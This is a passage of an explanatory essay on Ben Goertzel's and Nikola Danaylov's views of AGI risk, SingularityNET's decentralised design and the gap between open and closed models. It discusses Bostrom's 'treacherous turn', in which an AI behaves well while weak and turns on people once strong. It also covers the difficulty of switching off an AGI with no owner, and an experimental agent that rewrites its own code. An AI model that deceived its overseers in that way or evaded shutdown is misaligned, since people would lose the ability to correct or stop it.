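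His main new argument was that some of the danger is specific to AI that maximises a fixed reward. He applied this to Bostrom's imagined machine, which is given the goal of making people smile and paralyses their faces into constant smiles. Goertzel preferred "open-ended intelligence", a theory by David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas in which a mind keeps revising its goals as it deals with the world. Such a mind could notice that the smiles were a silly goal and drop it, but it could also drop a good goal. The paper gives little reason to expect concern for people to last, beyond Goertzel's intuition that cooperative systems would be more open to correction.

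He had worked on this problem by 2026, when he told Shapira in a debate that he had a "reasonably rigorous math argument" that an AGI which was already compassionate, and had the right design, would probably stay that way as it rewrote itself. This is more hopeful than his 2015 view. The argument works best for a superintelligence, which could simulate the effects of a change before making it. He had not managed to prove the same for an AGI only just at human level. He had also tried, without success, to convince himself that an AI that started out nasty would become kind.

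This leaves a serious gap, because Goertzel thinks the period between the first AGI and superintelligence is the most dangerous. When Shapira asked Goertzel for his probability of doom, Goertzel picked "π percent", or about 3%. He was joking, since he doesn't believe anyone has a rational way to estimate it.

He also granted that a superintelligence with terrible values could probably exist, but called the orthogonality thesis "dishonest and misleading" because it ignores which combinations of intelligence and values are likely. Shapira argued that people and machines share the same "game board", so one side's success could mean the other's failure. Goertzel called this a childish way to look at the universe. He accepted that machines would become enormously better at getting results, but compared this to his own ability to beat his five-year-old daughter at playground games, which is hardly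 the point of his life. The comparison works because he loves his daughter, and he and Shapira disagree about whether a superintelligence would feel anything similar about people.

Goertzel answers that people can raise an AGI to be compassionate. He has five children, and he says the three who are grown are "pretty nice people". Shapira objected that much of children's compassion is built in. Goertzel agreed that they are born with the capacity for it and that AGI designers would have to build an equivalent, which is a large part of what his critics think is so difficult. He considers it a major engineering project, comparable to others that people have managed.

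His team has begun to see small failures of this kind. OmegaClaw, an experimental agent that combines a language model with a symbolic memory, can rewrite its own code. It has sometimes disabled itself, or badly misunderstood what a user wanted and done the wrong thing. The developers now have it try changes on a copy first. This is a modest example of Goertzel's 2010 plan working, because the developers found a fault in a weak system and reduced the danger. The team had not yet added the agent's planned beneficial goals, so the experiments could not show whether such goals would last.

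### The disagreement in 2026

Goertzel and his critics no longer disagree much about takeoff speed. He told Shapira that he expects a massive increase in capability within six to 12 months of human-level AGI, and that it might take that long only because the AGI would be careful about changing itself. He thinks such an AGI could make its own software 10 to 100 times more efficient without new hardware, and that better chips could add a similar gain within another year or two. In 2015 he had said only that the gap between human-level AI and the singularity would be significantly shorter than the 16 years Kurzweil allowed. METR estimates that AI has helped to roughly double the pace of progress at Anthropic, which gives some support to the idea of a quick takeoff, although a doubling is far short of a hard takeoff.

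In 2010, Goertzel wanted humanity to study early AGI, develop a theory of its ethics and then choose what to do. If his forecast is even roughly right, humanity would have only six to 12 months for this, which is very little time. In his favour, researchers have already had several years to study capable AI systems without a hard takeoff.

Whether people can teach an AI good values is harder to settle. Goertzel argued in 2010 that people grasp values mostly through experience and empathy, so a machine would learn them best by dealing with people in real life. Language models give him part of what he wanted, since they can discuss human morals in detail even though nobody defined those morals mathematically. But an AI can understand human values without caring about them, so Muehlhauser's Riemann machine could know them perfectly well and still take the resources people live on.

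Good behaviour in tests may not settle it either. Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win. In his 2015 review, Goertzel replied that there was no reason to think this especially likely, and that researchers could look for it in experiments on AI below human level. Such experiments could show which designs are prone to it. But a weak system might behave well only because it is weak, so its good results are limited evidence of how a stronger one would behave.

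Today's leading models have not destroyed humanity, even though nobody has proved them safe. This is evidence against the most extreme comments on Goertzel's blog, but only weak evidence against the original argument, which was about much more capable machines.

Goertzel would have liked a proof himself. He told Shapira that he and MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, had run into the same difficulty, which was that the best theorems assume nearly unlimited computing power and reveal little about systems only just big enough for general intelligence. He now thinks the main obstacle is that nobody has a workable formal description of the human world for a proof to refer to. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, has proposed a more limited use of proof. He would replace the world's software with programs that a computer can formally verify, so that a narrow AI could check that no rogue AI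 was forming. Goertzel likes the idea, though he doubts it would guarantee safety, and complains that the money goes to copies of ChatGPT and killer robots instead.

Goertzel can fairly say that he has still not heard a good argument that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. But his alternative to proof is also unfinished, because it relies on experiments with weak systems to produce a theory that holds for much stronger ones. If AGI arrives around 2029, as he forecasts, there is not much time left to find that theory.

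## Who should steer AI, and towards what

Goertzel doesn't want any single company or government to control AGI. In 2017, he launched SingularityNET, a network on which AI programs offer services to people and to one another. It uses a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep copies of so that none of them can rewrite it alone. The blockchain handles listings and payments, while the AI programs run on machines their owners choose.

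### How a request moves through SingularityNET

Suppose a developer has written a program that summarises documents. She lists it in a blockchain registry that customers can search by organisation, service name or tag, according to SingularityNET's published code. She also runs a "daemon", software that runs between her program and the network. According to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, the daemon checks authorisation and payment on the blockchain, then passes the request to the AI.

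A customer who wants a summary puts tokens, the network's digital currency, into an escrow contract, a program on the blockchain that holds money for both sides. He then opens a payment channel, which reserves some of those tokens for this developer. Say he reserves 100 tokens and each summary costs 2. He sends a signed promise of 2 tokens with his first request, 4 with his second, and 6 with his third, and each promise replaces the one before. The developer can cash the latest promise whenever she likes, so three sales need only one payment on the blockchain, where every transaction carries a fee. If she disappears, the customer can take back the unclaimed tokens once the channel expires.

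The escrow contract can't check the quality of a summary, but a customer who gets a bad one can stop after one request, having lost 2 tokens. *AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (Mafrur, 2025), a review of such projects, notes that the network also tracks reputations.

The customer can also be a program. If a document is in Bulgarian, the summariser could find a translation program in the registry, open its own channel and pay for the translation from what it earned. The project promised in its white paper, which Bitcoin Magazine quoted around the launch, that AI agents could "exchange work and subcontract". This is roughly cognitive synergy between programs with different owners. Goertzel told Shapira that in 2017 hardly anyone took notice of the idea of agents paying agents, and that everyone now accepts it.

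The case for the network was also commercial. According to an abstract on the Lifeboat Foundation's site, many businesses cannot afford to develop their own AI, while independent developers lack visibility and income. A shared market could help both.

Token holders vote on major decisions, and the SingularityNET Foundation leads strategy and a grant programme called Deep Funding. According to Built on Cardano, a directory of blockchain projects, the Foundation was to handle daily management at first, in the hope that the network would eventually govern itself. Mafrur found that the Foundation still oversaw the network in April 2025.

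By then the network's applications included medical research, translation, robotics and finance. Mafrur's examples are Rejuve, which studies ageing, and NuNet, which works on sharing computing power. He describes adoption as gradual but growing. In 2024 SingularityNET and two other blockchain projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, announced that they were merging their tokens to form the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance. Shapira put the ASI token's total value at $541 million on the day of his 2026 debate with Goertzel. Goertzel joked that building a token called ASI is easier than building the real thing. He planned to launch a new blockchain, ASI Chain, around the end of 2026, with contracts written in Hyperon's language, MeTTa.

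Developers were still updating the daemon in March 2026, when 52 people had starred (bookmarked) its code on GitHub. That count is a crude measure of one component, but it doesn't suggest a large community of outside developers.

### Goertzel's case for decentralised AI

The technical idea of decentralised AI is much older than SingularityNET. Goertzel told Shapira in 2026 that as soon as the web appeared, he wanted to run parts of an AI on machines all over the world, with no central owner. This is a late recollection, but Webmind, his company of the late 1990s, is consistent with it. In his 2010 essay on the Scary Idea, he was more concerned with studying early AGI and deciding what to do next than with decentralised control. Decentralised control was clearly central to his work by 2017, when he started a company around it.

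His early arguments were partly about data. In Epicenter's *SingularityNET*, an interview from around 2018, he complained that he bought his phone and paid for its connection, yet its data went to large corporations and probably to governments, and he could not easily see what they did with it. He called this mostly an inconvenience for the time being, but said it would become more serious if large stores of data gave their owners a head start towards AGI. He proposed that people keep their data encrypted under their own keys and choose who could use which parts, though he admitted that this would go against the business models of companies worth trillions of dollars.

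He also worried about what the owners of AI would want from it. SingularityNET's 2.0 white paper (2019) says that the benefits of AI should not go only to a few powerful institutions. The company's entry in SoftwareOne's *SingularityNET* adds that AGI should not be tied to the narrow goals of one corporation or even one country.

By 2026 Goertzel described this as a matter of survival. He told Shapira he feared that the builders of the first AGI would think about their own wealth and power instead of the good of all sentient beings. He also feared an arms race in which an American AGI and a Chinese one each had to modify itself faster than the other. An AGI in such a race might not have time to test its changes first, as a careful one would.

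In London Futurists' *Creating Benevolent Decentralized AGI*, the notes to an undated interview, Goertzel wants AGI to develop "more like Linux or the Internet" than like Windows or the mobile phone business. Linux is an operating system that volunteers and companies build together and anyone may copy. The notes to UX Magazine's *Ben Goertzel on the Decentralization of AI* also compare today's struggle over AI to the one between central control and open systems that shaped the internet.

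Linux shows that an open project can compete with very rich companies. That matters to Goertzel, who doesn't expect to raise more money than OpenAI or Anthropic and hopes to attract volunteer developers instead. But Linux is a weaker example of spreading power. Google's Android, which is half of the phone business he wants to avoid, runs on the Linux kernel. Anyone may copy the kernel, but Google still has a great deal of control over most Android phones.

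### Who could stop it, and who would own it

Shapira asked how a world full of independent, superhuman AIs would stay in balance. If one of them tried to take over, the others would have to stop it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, but nobody could do that to an AGI spread across thousands of machines with no owner. SingularityNET is nowhere near this today, since each developer can turn off her own program. But Goertzel is aiming for it, and that is hard to reconcile with his 2010 plan, which allowed for a pause, because somebody has to be able to enforce a pause.

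Goertzel's long-run answer is the "mindplex", a word Yudkowsky coined at his request for something between a mind and a society. He expects superintelligences to exchange parts of their thinking directly, and so to coordinate far better than people do. He also argues that agents who share ideas can solve more hard problems than agents who hide things from one another.

That may be true of the group but not of every member. Two farmers who share a well may produce more in total than two who fight over it, but one could still do better by taking all the water if he could get away with it. Goertzel accepts that a mindplex could be malevolent, so his argument depends on most of the AIs already caring about people, and decentralisation doesn't make them care.

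His answer is different for the dangerous period between the first AGI and superintelligence. He thinks the realistic options then are that many groups around the world each have their own AGI, or that Trump, Xi and Putin each control one. He would like a wise, democratic world government to set the pace, but doesn't expect one in the next few years. He thinks people will see a network without an owner as either essential for good AGI or "really scary", depending on how much they trust those three men.

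This is his best argument, because he compares decentralisation with a plausible alternative instead of an ideal one. But he leaves out a third option, a few competing companies under government regulation. That arrangement has obvious faults, but regulators would at least know which companies to order to stop.

Computing power is a more practical problem. A program listed on a blockchain could easily be running on a server rented from a large company. Mafrur found that many AI-token projects depend heavily on computation outside the blockchain, and that many seem to copy centralised AI services and add token payments and votes. Goertzel says his projects need much more computing power, and he hopes to get some of it from people's phones and laptops as well as from server farms. This could work for jobs that split into many small, separate pieces, but training a large neural network is much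 harder to spread out because the processors have to exchange results constantly and home connections are slow. OmegaClaw also relies on standard language models for much of its ability.

Votes tied to tokens can be just as concentrated. If each token carries one vote, a holder with 2 million tokens outvotes a thousand people with 1,000 each. Outsiders can also buy votes. At the price Shapira quoted, half of all ASI tokens would cost about $270 million. Buying that many would push the price up, and many would not be for sale, but the sum is small for the companies Goertzel wants to keep from controlling AI. The project also reserved tokens to pay developers, so the founders' side may have a lot of votes, depending on the rules.

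Goertzel discussed the token with Shapira mainly as a way to pay people and programs. OpenBGI, a new project with for-profit and non-profit arms, is his closest thing to a reply on governance. He wants agreements between the two arms that would stop the for-profit from overpowering the non-profit once AGI arrives. This is a sensible precaution, but it relies much more on contracts and trustees than on token votes.

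### The gap between open and closed models

Open-weight models already spread AI without a token. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run a copy. Closed models stay on their developers' servers. Goertzel would seem to have little hope of competing with big technology companies if open models fell years behind closed ones. But if open models kept up, nobody could stop a dangerous ability from spreading for long.

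Neither has happened. Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of capabilities. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably a better guide to how models handle unfamiliar work, because developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen. The gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

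According to Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, a task becomes much cheaper once an open model can do it. But the newsletter describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because closed ones keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

A gap of a few months is good news for Goertzel in one respect, because it means the leading companies have not managed to keep advanced AI to themselves. A small developer can build on a model that would have been among the best in the world less than a year earlier.

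But AI now improves a lot in a few months. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a model four months behind could handle tasks about half as long as the leading model's, and one eight to ten months behind could handle tasks about a fifth to a seventh as long. A lag of four to ten months would also take up at least a third, and possibly all, of the six to 12 months Goertzel expects between AGI and something far more capable. Closed companies also have stronger models they haven't released, so the true gap is larger. If a closed company gets to AGI first, open models may arrive too late to provide the balance he wants.

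Open weights also don't make AI decentralised in his full sense. Many people can run DeepSeek's R1, but one company built it and decided what went into it.

There is also some evidence for the worry about stopping AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a report of 29 October 2026 on GLM 5.3, an open model that worked out how to attack old versions of Firefox by studying repairs to the browser's code. Firefox's developers publish these repairs before the updated version reaches users, and GLM 5.3 produced working one-click attacks for six releases. A company could block such requests on a closed model once it learned of them, but nobody can recall an open model from every computer that has a copy. Control is therefore hard to recover after release, though the result doesn't show that open models do more harm than good overall, since defenders can use the same model to find security holes.

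### Danaylov's change of mind

Danaylov's views have moved further than Goertzel's. In Philosophy Portal's 2026 interview *The Technological Singularity as Story*, he recalls reading Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* at about the same time, in 2006. He thought they were practically the same book, except that the novel presented Kurzweil's graphs through characters he cared about. For the next four or five years he was "a total singularity fan" who could see the world only through that idea.

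Danaylov credits the science fiction writer Karl Schroeder, whom he interviewed around the early 2010s, with changing this. Schroeder told him to treat the singularity like a camera lens, which brings some things forward and distorts others, so a photographer should sometimes take it off and try another. By the time of a June 2015 discussion, after five years of the show, Danaylov was less convinced that the singularity would happen at all. The synopsis gives no reason, but it mentions a need for diversity in the future and doubts about accelerating returns, both of which he later developed.

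A year later, Danaylov was arguing that "technology is not enough", a claim more about what technology is for than whether it will advance. He didn't simply become a pessimist, though. According to Mind Matters (2021), his 2017 book of interviews, *Conversations with the Future*, still offered reasons not to fear the singularity, among them immortality, utopia and space travel.

Danaylov's clearest statement on control came in August 2021 in *Chapter 11* (Danaylov, 2021), part of a book he was publishing online. He argued that an AI will reflect where it is made. A military laboratory's AI would tend to see people as allies and enemies, and a company's would see customers and products. An open-source community's might see parents, coders or friends. He thought the military and commercial kinds were most likely, given who was paying. He wanted AI to have a decentralised, non-hierarchical story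 about itself, because he thought this would be safer and that "a multiplicity is ethically better than a singularity".

Much of that is close to Goertzel's own view. But an AI's origins don't determine how it behaves, and Danaylov gives little evidence that they do. For example, an open-source model can end up in a weapon, since anyone may use it.

Danaylov also has a slogan, that technology is the how and not the why or what. It was in his show notes by May 2020. In the essay *Get Your Why before AI* (Danaylov, 2024), he argues that intelligence helps people get what they want, but they need wisdom to decide what to want. He thinks many people now treat technology as a religion, with entrepreneurs as its prophets, and warns that a society with unlimited technical power and no ethics is doomed.

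By July 2026 Danaylov was treating the singularity itself as a story. Kurzweil describes history as six epochs that end with the universe waking up. In *The Singularity Is a Story, Not a Prison*, Danaylov (2026) calls this creationism in scientific clothing, because it promises heaven and gives humanity a special role. He objects just as strongly to Silicon Valley's claim that nobody can stop or redirect technology. He grew up in communist Bulgaria, which had much the same machines as the West but a very different society, and to him this proves that the big choices are ethical and political.

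It is a good argument against the idea that machines dictate politics, but it works less well for a superintelligence, which, unlike trains and factories, might make its own choices. He partly allows for this when he tells Philosophy Portal that people will be in trouble if they lose control of the "context", meaning the purposes and values that determine what matters to an AI.

No direct exchange between Danaylov and Goertzel on these questions has turned up, so this comparison relies on what each has said separately. They agree that narrow commercial or military aims are dangerous and that people can still affect the outcome. They differ most on whether to hurry. When Shapira asked Goertzel to imagine a dial that would double the speed of everyone's AI research, he said he would turn it up, because he thinks his own group can get there first. Danaylov wants people to decide what AI is for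 before they get it.

They also disagree about who should be in charge afterwards. Goertzel expects advanced AI to outgrow whatever people plan for it, and thinks building the values of one part of society in 2026 into a superintelligence would be dangerous and impractical. Danaylov told Philosophy Portal that technology should be the slave and people the master. This is hard to reconcile with his 2021 chapter, in which he called for an end to hierarchy between humans and machines.

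In practice, Danaylov has been willing to choose between large companies, and in 2026 he cancelled ChatGPT and switched to Claude. He wrote in his notes for Singularity.FM that Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that OpenAI took the deal within hours. He was judging the companies by their values, whereas Goertzel wants a system that would not depend on any company's values.
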